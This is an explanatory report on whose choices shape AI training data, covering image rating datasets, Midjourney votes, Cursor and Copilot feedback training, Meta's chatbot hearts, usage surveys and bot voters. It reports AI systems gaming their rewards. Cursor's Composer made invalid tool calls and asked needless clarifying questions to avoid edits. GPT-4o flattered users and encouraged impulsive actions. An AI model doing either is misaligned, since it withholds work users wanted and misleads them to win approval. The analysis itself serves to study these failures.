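The raters' tastes may not explain all of these results. Most of the rated images were contest photographs, which could explain why realistic pictures score well. But a third of the images came from the SAC volunteers, who supposedly liked fantasy and the esoteric. Either the photographers' scores outweighed theirs, the volunteers' tastes were more conventional than the dataset's makers thought, or something other than taste produced the result.

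CLIP, the image encoder, may explain some of the low scores. The predictor can give higher scores for a quality only if CLIP's numbers represent it, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which pictures it trained CLIP on. If CLIP represents cubist paintings poorly, raters who love cubism can't raise those paintings' scores much. The raters also probably saw few museum photographs of pots or armour, so the predictor had to extrapolate from other photographs and AI-generated images, and a low score for an Egyptian jar may not reflect anyone's opinion of such jars.

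Websites had an earlier influence, because they determined which pictures LAION could score. LAION collected pictures that had a text description in the web page's code, which fewer than 40 percent of web images have. Buschek and Thorp found about 155 million pictures from Pinterest, 140 million from the shopping platform Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations. Shop owners often write these descriptions for search engines.

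LAION then used CLIP to discard pictures whose match with their descriptions scored below a cutoff. Raising that cutoff by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pictures, more than Stable Diffusion's entire aesthetic subset contained. The raters' scores affected the selection only after these steps.

The aesthetic filter also changed the mix of websites. Shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts dominate the pictures that scored at least 4.5. Above 6.5, Taylor and colleagues found many more from sites where independent artists and photographers post their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. This could explain some of the caption results. If portrait photographers write "woman" in captions more often than shops do, a filter that favours portrait photography will favour that word too.

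The museum and WikiArt tests rule out this last explanation for their own results, because the researchers supplied the pictures themselves. But the tests can't separate the raters' effect from the encoder's. That would require training the same kind of predictor on other people's ratings while keeping CLIP, then replacing CLIP while keeping the ratings, and comparing which pictures pass. The audit doesn't include this experiment, so the ratings' origins suggest a cause but don't establish it.

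### Midjourney's more direct route

JourneyDB needs no predictor because each picture is included as a result of someone choosing it. A Midjourney user who upscales an image adds only that image to the dataset, while a single SAC rating shifts the scores of billions of images, so it would take far more work to dominate JourneyDB.

Sun and colleagues count images and prompts instead of people, so it is unknown whether any users dominated the dataset. The images come from 1,730,639 different prompts, an average of 2.7 images per prompt. Users could upscale several of the four images or run a prompt again, so some ideas received many more votes than others. Styles are also unequally represented, with a few common ones and many rare ones.

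Midjourney also asks users to vote openly on pairs of images. In an older help page, *Earn Free Hours*, it offers an hour of fast computing time to each of the 2,000 subscribers who rank the most images in a day. The offer rewards quantity, so people who click quickly gain both the prize and more influence.

Midjourney suspended the reward because of "extensive automation / abuse", which it put at "perhaps as much as 50%" in an undated announcement, *Halting free-gpu rewards*. It isn't clear whether this means half of the rankings or half of the participants. If half of the rankings were random clicks, a genuine preference of 60 to 40 would appear in the data as 55 to 45, with the same favourite but half the margin.

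Midjourney later restored the prize and, in *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, announced new systems for detecting bots. It still offers a free GPU hour to the top 2,000 daily raters, according to its current help page, *Complete Tasks*.

Midjourney now holds "rating parties" before it releases a new model. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!* asked users to choose the more beautiful of two images or skip the pair. It warned that some images were "plain/boring/unopinionated and even bad" on purpose, to help the system learn what the community wanted. A second round, announced in *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, lasted one day and focused on images containing text. The final round was under way by 21 February 2026, according to 2236-io's *Midjourney V8 Entering Final Testing Phase, Release Imminent* (2026). Midjourney's *High-res rating* has since asked for more votes, this time on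 large images.

At these parties, Midjourney picks other people's prompts at random, and users judge the resulting images. Someone who writes a thousand prompts no longer votes on a thousand images of their own ideas, although their prompts are more likely to come up. The company has more control over what users vote on than it does with upscaling, because it decides which kinds of image to compare and when. In its announcements, it explains how to vote but not how it combines the votes. If it simply trained on the winners, each pair would act as a pool of two, which favours the majority.

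Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party* describes the last V8 round as a way to calibrate personalisation, which adjusts the generator to each user's own choices. People with different tastes can then get different pictures, so there is less need to pick one winner for everyone. The pseudonymous writer gwern made 5,445 rankings in a week to try this feature and found that it helped against the "Midjourney look" of bright colours and a single central figure. But the rankings after about the first 400 seemed to add little. If the company also uses rankings to train its shared model, those later 5,000 or so would still affect what everybody else sees.

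### How typical the case is

Researchers could trace the Stable Diffusion case because Pressman and LAION published their data. Small open projects may also be unusually easy for a few people to dominate. Caldas Vianna (2023) argues in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* that rating sites open to everyone mostly attract people who already care about AI images. This probably applies to Midjourney's rating parties too, but a service with many more users does not necessarily depend on 50 of them.

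A later project to collect ratings for LAION was also lopsided. Volunteers for the AI Horde, a network that shares computing power for generating images, gave 191,914 ratings in about two weeks. dbzer0's *The AI Horde Aesthetic and Artifacts Rating now on HuggingFace* reports that 91 percent of the ratings came through a single program, ArtBot, and that 63 percent of the rated images had only one rating. These figures don't show how many people used ArtBot, so the ratings may have come from a broad group or from a few enthusiasts.

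Developers can avoid such concentration by recruiting raters deliberately. Rapidata's *Beyond Image Preferences* reports that 152,684 people made 1.5 million judgements for its dataset of AI-generated images, with at least 20 ratings per image on each criterion. That is about ten judgements per person, compared with about 600 in SAC.

It is hard to establish how often commercial image models depend on a group as small as SAC's, because companies now disclose less about their training data. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI's documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a 2024 model, mentions "filtered publicly available data" but doesn't name the filter or the people whose ratings, if any, were used to train it.

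## Product logs: accepted suggestions and thumbs-up ratings used in training

The ratings behind Stable Diffusion came from public datasets, so outsiders could count them. Companies that make coding assistants and chatbots keep their users' choices in private logs, but some have described how they train models on those choices.

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, comes closest to pure keep-or-discard voting. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts the next change to the code. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject.

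They illustrate the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25 percent. To set any other threshold t, a developer can give accepted suggestions a reward of 1 − t and rejected ones a reward of −t. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

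The model maximizes the simple reward by showing the suggestion with the highest chance of acceptance in each situation, or nothing if that chance is below 25 percent. This is approval voting with a minimum level of support. Suppose 70 percent of the decisions in some situation come from programmers who accept style A 60 percent of the time and never accept style B, and the rest come from programmers with the opposite taste. A's acceptance rate is 42 percent and B's is 18 percent, so the model should show A to everyone. Even if it couldn't produce A, it should show nothing rather than B. But the model also sees the surrounding code, and if that reveals which style the programmer uses, the model can show each group the style it prefers.

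The training method works only with responses to the current model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with most other developers, who train on fixed datasets or pay people to label outputs, and release a new model every few months.

The resulting model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28 percent higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain comes from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. For example, if the old accept rate was 30 percent, programmers accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions instead, of which they would accept 303 and reject 487.

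### One vote per suggestion

Each suggestion that Tab shows contributes separately to the training update, and Jackson and colleagues mention no correction for how many suggestions each person sees. The people who type most therefore contribute most to training. Cursor doesn't publish how many suggestions Tab shows, but the number must be well below 400 million a day if the model often shows nothing.

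When the model withholds suggestions, users also have fewer chances to give feedback. If programmers with an unusual style reject nearly everything, the model learns to show less in that kind of code, so they have fewer suggestions to accept or reject. A few suggestions still appear because training involves some randomness, but the people whom the model serves worst gradually lose influence over it.

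An earlier version of GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, may have had a similar effect. In a 2022 analysis described by Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. One feature was whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, so their response to one suggestion could affect whether they got another to accept or reject.

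Developers must also decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion. Cursor doesn't say how it treats such cases.

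### How Composer gamed its signal

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can turn users' responses into a new version about every five hours. Cursor runs each version through a set of tests before release, so it can reject what the users' responses have produced.

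In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often after this training, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version also responded 10.3 percent faster, which may explain some of the improvement. Leaving an edit in the code is a more considered judgment than pressing Tab, because the programmer has had time to run it.

During training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The agent has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on difficult tasks to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed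 that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

Tab's reward is designed to let the model show no suggestion, because unwanted suggestions distract people. Composer's reward unintentionally gave the agent a similar option, which it used to avoid work that users wanted done.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each attempt to game the reward works like a bug report. This holds for problems that someone notices quickly. But users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so an edit with a security flaw found a year later may already have counted as a success.

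### Copilot users vote on models

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but it explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A 100-character suggestion that users accept a fifth of the time adds more code on average (20 characters) than a 10-character suggestion they accept half the time (5 characters), even though its acceptance rate is lower.

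GitHub therefore began to measure accepted and retained characters as well, meaning suggested text that remains in the final code. A newer model raised this measure by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent. GitHub used these figures to decide which model to release, while the reward in training scored whether code was valid, relevant and helpful. Users' behavior thus helped choose between whole models, each of which might please them in some situations and annoy them in others.

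GitHub chose models for a second feature, which suggests edits to existing code, in much the same way. It trained them on recordings of volunteers inside the company and on grades from a large AI model, then compared the best candidates by how often users accepted or hid their suggestions. Nearly thirty candidates failed over one summer. The next model to succeed showed 24.5 percent fewer suggestions with a 26.5 percent higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about 4 percent fewer suggestions in total. GitHub acknowledges "no universal preference" among developers, some of whom wanted more suggestions and others fewer. A single default can't satisfy both groups, and selecting for a high acceptance rate favours those who want fewer.

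Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has allowed itself to train directly on the suggestions that Copilot users accept or modify and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out. This applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, but not to Business and Enterprise. Students and teachers who get Pro for free are also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. GitHub therefore doesn't train on the choices of many people who use Copilot at work. Employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, are an exception, because GitHub was already using their data.

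### How few people rate a chatbot's answers

Programmers have to accept or reject a suggestion to get on with their work, but rating a chatbot's answer takes extra effort. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users gave a heart to about 0.1 percent of messages from Meta's chatbot.

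More people give feedback in words, such as "wrong" or "try again". *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations (about 4 percent) contain written feedback. The three rates are shares of users, messages and conversations respectively, so they can't be compared directly.

There is less evidence about how people who rate answers differ from those who don't. Meta's users gave hearts most often for recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations with the chatbot, and often at the end of a conversation. *Constraining Participation* (2024) examines how ChatGPT's feedback buttons amplify some perspectives and marginalise others. Its survey covered people who had submitted feedback, so it can't show what the majority who hadn't would have said.

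Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users about what stops them from giving good feedback. One of the four barriers they identified was that users often can't verify an answer. This could skew ratings towards tone, which anyone can judge, and away from accuracy. In a second study, 20 people gave more frequent and more useful feedback with an interface designed to remove the barriers, so a company can change how often users give feedback by redesigning its interface.

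Companies could also collect people's preferences without their knowledge. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. Adding these signals improved a program's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer from 55 to 64 percent. Such a system could include nearly everyone, but it would still get many people's preferences wrong, and heavy users would still count for more.

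### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They labelled a message 1 if it got one and 0 if it didn't, so a user who ignored the button counted the same as one who disliked the message. They also raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data from 0.1 to 10 percent to give the model enough examples of them.

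The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot on a combination of rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards, based on expert annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, and only the weight on hearts differed. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
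|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye more often, because training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

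The 28 percent increase was small in absolute terms, at 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users who wanted help with a spreadsheet, and who may never have clicked a heart, got a model trained partly on the hearts from those conversations.

Hearts are some evidence of satisfaction. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. But people who already like a product may click more hearts and come back more often, so this doesn't show that training for hearts makes users happier in the long run. The heart predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

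### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI saw a more serious effect when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. In the company's early assessment, these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It suspected that the ratings had made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it didn't publish a test that isolated their effect.

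A modest change in the weight given to users' ratings can change which answer wins. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on users' ratings, and the ratings have weight w. The flattering answer has the higher total if 0.5w is greater than 0.2, or w is above 0.4. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 would therefore switch the winner from the frank answer to the flattering one.

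Before the launch, a small group of users tried the model, and the results suggested they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers found its behaviour "slightly off". The company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for flattery in its reviews and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good.

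### Was the ballot or the counting at fault?

The flattery could have come from ratings that overrepresented the users who like it. Suppose 30 percent of users like flattering answers and give them a thumbs-up 3 percent of the time, while the other 70 percent dislike them and give a thumbs-down 1 percent of the time. The ratings are then 56 percent positive, although most users dislike the answers. Counting every user's preference equally, whether or not they rated an answer, would reverse the result.

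The rating question itself could also have been at fault. If nearly everyone enjoys a compliment when it arrives, flattery wins under approval voting, Borda and Condorcet, and weighting users equally doesn't change the result. People might still reject the flattery if someone asked them a week later, after they had seen the same enthusiasm for their worst ideas.

OpenAI's account gives some support to the second explanation. In its pre-launch tests, OpenAI looked at side-by-side comparisons and usage data as well as thumbs ratings. Usage data includes people who never rate anything, so the favourable result probably didn't depend only on enthusiastic raters. But OpenAI didn't report separate figures for each measure, and the testers were a small share of its users.

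Ratings of another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, provide stronger evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

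The pattern changed when users expressed regret, for example about sending a message Claude had drafted that didn't sound like them. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values received far fewer positive ratings than average. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed the error. So a thumbs-up seems to reflect how users feel about an answer before its consequences are clear.

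This study covers only people who chose to rate, which may have skewed the counts. It also doesn't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer. People who seek relationship advice may be more generous raters than people who want code fixed, although the researchers found similar patterns within each subject area.

The sycophancy seems more likely to have come from what the ratings measured than from who gave them. OpenAI's remedies address different parts of the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which changes what is measured. It also planned to offer several default personalities, so that 500 million weekly users wouldn't need to share one. This helps people with different tastes, but it does little about flattery that almost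 everyone enjoys at first. OpenAI was also exploring "democratic feedback" on the model's default behaviour, which could change whose preferences count. Whether a company should put people's later judgement above their clicks is a moral question.

### What the companies leave out

None of these companies reports how many decisions each user contributes. Cursor gives the number of requests but not the number of users who made them. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many ratings it used or how much weight it gave them. Han and colleagues disclose their weights and the rate of hearts, but not whether a few users gave most of the hearts.

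This omission also makes Meta's results less certain. Han and colleagues calculated statistical significance as if every message were independent. The original version received about 1,000 hearts per million messages, and the version with a weight of 0.1 received 1,097. If everyone who gave hearts gave exactly two, the variance would double and this difference would no longer be significant, but the 28 percent increase would still be significant.

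Privacy rules can make it harder to correct for some users submitting more ratings than others. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before it uses the feedback. This protects users, but staff who work with the ratings can't give each person equal weight unless someone calculated the weights before the link was removed.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training. The users who care most about privacy therefore have a reason not to rate answers.

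A company could reveal how concentrated its users' votes are, without identifying anyone, by publishing only the average number of decisions per user and the average of the squared counts. If these were 50 and 25,000, for example, the effective number of voters would be 50²/25,000, or one tenth, of the number of users.

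## Usage counts and surveys of who the curators are

The companies that train on product logs don't publish how many decisions each user makes, so outsiders have to use other sources to infer who the curators are. Surveys and usage statistics indicate who uses AI systems and who visits the sites where people share AI outputs. Activity logs show how much of the posting and voting comes from a few of those people.

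### Who uses chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49 percent of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026. Use was more common among adults under 30 (66 percent) than among those 65 and over (23 percent), and among people with upper incomes (66 percent) than among those with lower incomes (41 percent). Roughly seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, so many of them will probably have no part in choosing which AI outputs are kept for now.

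About 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and use was growing faster in lower-income countries, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users. Over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

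Usage still differs greatly between countries. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates from web traffic that, on average across the countries it covers, 28 percent of the population used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in January 2026. The estimate for Singapore was 63 percent. These estimates depend on one company's traffic data and are less reliable for small countries.

The closest thing to a published activity weight is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which reports what share of ChatGPT messages each group sends. The sample excludes people who have opted out of training, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. For the present question this is an advantage, because those people's messages mostly don't reach training anyway. Rijo gives these figures:

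| Senders | Share of messages, July 2024 | Share of messages, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| People with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

The world has about as many people over 65 as people aged 18 to 24, so a young adult has around ten times the weight of an older one. In the American survey, adults under 30 were only about three times as likely as those over 65 to use a chatbot. Part of the difference may come from young people sending more messages each, and part from countries with younger users. OpenAI found that people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages in India.

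The youngest adults' share fell by more than a fifth in just over two years, whereas the proofs about voting rules assume that these shares are fixed. Early users also come to count for more than newcomers, because people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

The two sources seem to conflict on women's use. In the American survey, 20 percent of women and 27 percent of men used a chatbot daily, yet people with feminine names send over half of ChatGPT's messages. These findings can both be right, because equal shares of American men and women use ChatGPT, while men are more likely to use Gemini, Grok, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Women may therefore have less weight in the logs of ChatGPT's rivals. The balance also varies by country, with women's names especially common among senders in Brazil and Poland, and men's names in Pakistan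 and Bangladesh. OpenAI infers gender from first names and leaves out names it can't classify.

The mix of curators varies by topic even within ChatGPT. According to OpenAI data republished by Thrive Agency, a marketing firm, people aged 35 and over sent 40 percent of the messages about images and other media in March 2026, but 30 percent of those asking for technical help. Each kind of prompt has its own curation loop, so older users have about a third more influence over media than over technical help.

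Programmers who accept or reject code suggestions are harder to describe. OpenAI's figures leave out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and a survey of 5,000 adults includes too few programmers to draw many conclusions about them.

### Who is on the platforms

People who use AI don't necessarily use the sites where AI outputs compete for votes. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 26 percent of American adults use Reddit and 21 percent use X. About 40 percent of college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15 percent of people with a high school diploma or less.

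The next table shows how much the gender balance varies by platform. The chatbot figures come from Gottfried and colleagues, and the last column assumes that men are 49 percent of adults.

| Platform | Men who use it daily | Women who use it daily | Men's share of daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15% | 6% | 71% |
| YouTube | 58% | 39% | 59% |
| AI chatbots | 27% | 20% | 56% |
| Facebook | 44% | 60% | 41% |
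| TikTok | 19% | 28% | 39% |

An AI-generated picture would therefore be judged by a mostly male group of users on X and a mostly female one on Facebook or TikTok. A developer who collects popular pictures from only one of these sites also chooses whose preferences count, perhaps without meaning to.

Age differences are more consistent. On X, 18 percent of adults under 30 are daily users, compared with 4 percent of those 65 and over. On TikTok, the shares are 47 and 5 percent. Facebook is an exception, with similar shares of 49 and 45 percent.

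Gottfried and Park asked about eleven platforms, but Discord, where Midjourney's users picked their favourite images, was not among them.

### Who among them acts

According to the 90-9-1 rule, a popular rule of thumb, 90 percent of an online community only reads, 9 percent contributes occasionally and 1 percent contributes most of the content. Writers often apply it to any website, although posting, commenting and voting take very different amounts of effort.

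Comments on Reddit fit the rule fairly well. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) counted every comment from 2021. In a typical month, about 10 million people commented. Half of them commented only once, while the most active 20 percent wrote 84 percent of the comments. This split alone means that the effective number of voters is at most 28 percent of the number of commenters.

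These counts leave out silent readers, so they understate inequality, as *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) points out about news sites. A rough estimate for Reddit starts from the 18 percent of American adults, about 46 million people, who used the site in 2021. Even if every commenter had been an American adult, only about one in five of these users would have commented in a given month. Many commenters lived elsewhere, so the true share was probably lower, although some of the 46 million may have visited too rarely to count as members of a community.

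Inequality also grows with the size of the community. Machado and colleagues found that a subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums, with U commenters in a month has about

U + 0.33 · U^1.27

comments. By this formula, the average commenter writes about two comments in a forum of 100 commenters, five in a forum of 10,000 and fifteen in a forum of a million. Most of the extra comments come from a shrinking fraction of members. A dataset drawn from the largest forums will therefore depend more on enthusiasts than one drawn from many small forums, though inequality seems to level off in very large ones.

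#### Votes are harder to count than comments

Reddit shows how many votes a post has but not who cast them, so Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, asked 309 users to install a browser extension that recorded their clicks for a year. About half of them voted in fewer than 1 percent of their interactions with the site. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) reports that 16 percent of these users produced more than half of the interactions.

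This is less lopsided than commenting, but it doesn't refute the 90-9-1 rule. The volunteers had registered accounts and had responded to a post asking for participants, so they were probably more active than the average visitor. The study also had only 309 people, so it could easily have missed the rare users who vote thousands of times a month. The rule is a reasonable first guess for comments, but there is little evidence that it holds for votes.

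The log is better evidence of what a vote means. In 73 percent of cases, users voted on a post without first opening it or its comments, so an upvote on a long AI-written text may be a vote for its title. Users were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post on a page as with the tenth, so much of what people vote on depends on the site's ranking.

#### The heaviest users of a public chat log

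Chat logs can be far more lopsided than Reddit. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. Developers have since used the published log to fine-tune other models. People who chat more supply more of that training data, although a conversation isn't itself a decision to keep or discard an output.

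In a later version of the log with 2.64 million users, nearly 95 percent had a single conversation, as Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. The average was 1.8 conversations per user and the standard deviation was 247.9. When N people have activity counts with mean m and standard deviation s, the effective number of voters is

N / (1 + s²/m²),

which here is about 139, although the log holds 4.7 million conversations. The same figures imply that at least one user held more than 34,000 conversations, or nearly 40 a day for as long as the collection lasted.

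That user may have been several people, because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which a whole university might share. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, therefore removed every address with more than 161 conversations, along with those that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. The 3,099 addresses they removed were 0.17 percent of those in their copy of the log but accounted for 21 percent of the conversations.

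No remaining address had more than 161 conversations, so the effective number of voters among the other 2.5 million conversations must be at least 15,600. If a developer keeps the busiest addresses, those few have enormous influence, but removing them may also discard some real enthusiasts.

### A rough weight for men and women on X

The survey figures for X allow a rough estimate of how much weight American men and women have when X users like or ignore AI outputs. The estimate follows the four factors in the weight formula.

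1. **Population:** Of every 1,000 adults, about 490 are men and 510 are women.
2. **Adoption:** If 15 percent of the men and 6 percent of the women use X daily, that makes about 74 men and 31 women, so men are 71 percent of daily users. Sampling error could put the true figures at roughly 13 to 17 percent for men and 5 to 7 percent for women, which gives a range of 64 to 77 percent.
3. **Decisions per user:** The surveys don't count likes. On Reddit, Glenski and colleagues found that people who were more active cast more votes, but that votes made up about the same proportion of their activity. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that daily users of both sexes like equally often. If the women gave twice as many likes as the men, men's share would be 55 percent, and if the men gave twice as many, it would be 83 percent.
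4. **Chance of reaching training:** There are no figures for this either, so the estimate assumes that a like from a man and a like from a woman are equally likely to affect a training set.

The central estimate gives men 71 percent of the weight. The exact share is uncertain, but it is more certain that men have the majority. For women to reach half, those who use X daily would each need to contribute, on average, about 2.4 times as many decisions to training as men who do.

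Men may make up a larger share of the people who choose which AI outputs to post than of the people who vote on them. If daily chatbot use and daily X use are independent within each sex, 4.1 percent of men and 1.2 percent of women do both. Men would then be 76 percent of the people best placed to post AI outputs on X. But the two habits probably go together, and that would change the 76 percent figure if the link were stronger for one sex.

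The estimate leaves out users outside the United States and everyone who uses X less than once a day. Those less frequent users are about half of X's American users, though they presumably cast far fewer than half of the votes.

### Programs and paid accounts as voters

Some curators are programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the number of conversations late in WildChat's collection period. Many of the prompts followed identical templates for tasks such as translation, which suggests that programs were sending them through a service intended for human visitors. The researchers dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this traffic. A model trained on the full log learns from those programs as if they were unusually active human users.

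A developer can't tell that curators are programs just from how unequal their activity is, because activity among AI agents can be distributed much as it is among people. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) counted 15,082 accounts that had posted or commented. Only 6.7 percent had done so more than 20 times, while one account had written 2,480 comments. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found activity there about as concentrated as on networks of people.

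Upvotes can be a better clue. Sixteen Moltbook posts whose authors the researchers couldn't identify had received over 2 million upvotes, an average of about 127,000 each. That average is more than eight times the number of accounts that had ever posted or commented. Either many accounts only voted, or some voted more than once on the same post.

The damage such votes do depends on whether they are random or coordinated. Random clicks only narrow the winner's margin, as in the example of Midjourney's prize for ranking images, but someone who buys votes wants a particular result. If genuine users prefer one style to another by 60 to 40, a buyer can produce a tie by adding one vote for every five genuine ones, which makes bought votes a sixth of the total. If each bought account votes 50 times as often as a genuine user, the buyer needs only one account for every 250 genuine users.

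Developers deliberately install AI filters that select outputs before or after people do, and these filters usually have more influence than bots. A Midjourney user who upscales one image out of four passes over 75 percent of the candidates, while LAION's aesthetic predictor, at a cutoff of 6, rejects 99.5 percent of the images it scores.

The preferences built into a filter, however, come from people, often a small group of raters or paid annotators, so counting filters as voters means counting those people's preferences. LAION's predictor reflects its raters' judgements, and an AI judge that grades chatbot answers largely reflects its training data and its developers' instructions.

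### Surveys and logs seldom cover the same people

Few sources record both who people are and what they do. Researchers can read millions of conversations in WildChat's logs, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody has a clear picture of its users' demographics. They may have come for free access, because their country blocks ChatGPT, or to test what the models would refuse. Pew's surveys record who people are and how often they use a chatbot, but not which answers they rate.

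There is good evidence that young adults have more weight than their share of the population, because the pattern appears in both American surveys and worldwide message counts. Higher-income Americans probably have more weight too, but this is inferred only from adoption rates. The gap would shrink if lower-income users were more active than higher-income users. Whether men or women have more weight depends on the platform.

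Little is known about which outputs these groups prefer, so nobody can say how their extra weight changes the result. Hicke and Tomlinson provide some indirect evidence from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The heaviest users wrote more complex messages and asked for more professional and creative work than light users did. These differences were already present in their earliest conversations, so practice doesn't explain them. A log that counts every conversation equally will therefore contain more professional tasks than one that counts every user equally. But the study compares what people asked for, and people who ask for different things might still agree on which of two answers is better.

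Opinions about AI can't replace this missing information. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 percent of them expect AI to harm society, a larger share than in any older group. A company would be wrong to treat their heavy use as approval of its model's behaviour.

Karnam and colleagues show how researchers could join the two kinds of data. They paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them, along with their age, sex and country. Participants could earn another dollar by adding the list of answers they had rated. Researchers could use those lists to test whether men and women, or younger and older people, give a thumbs-up to different kinds of answer, but Karnam and colleagues used the donations to study what people discussed with ChatGPT and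 how they related to it.

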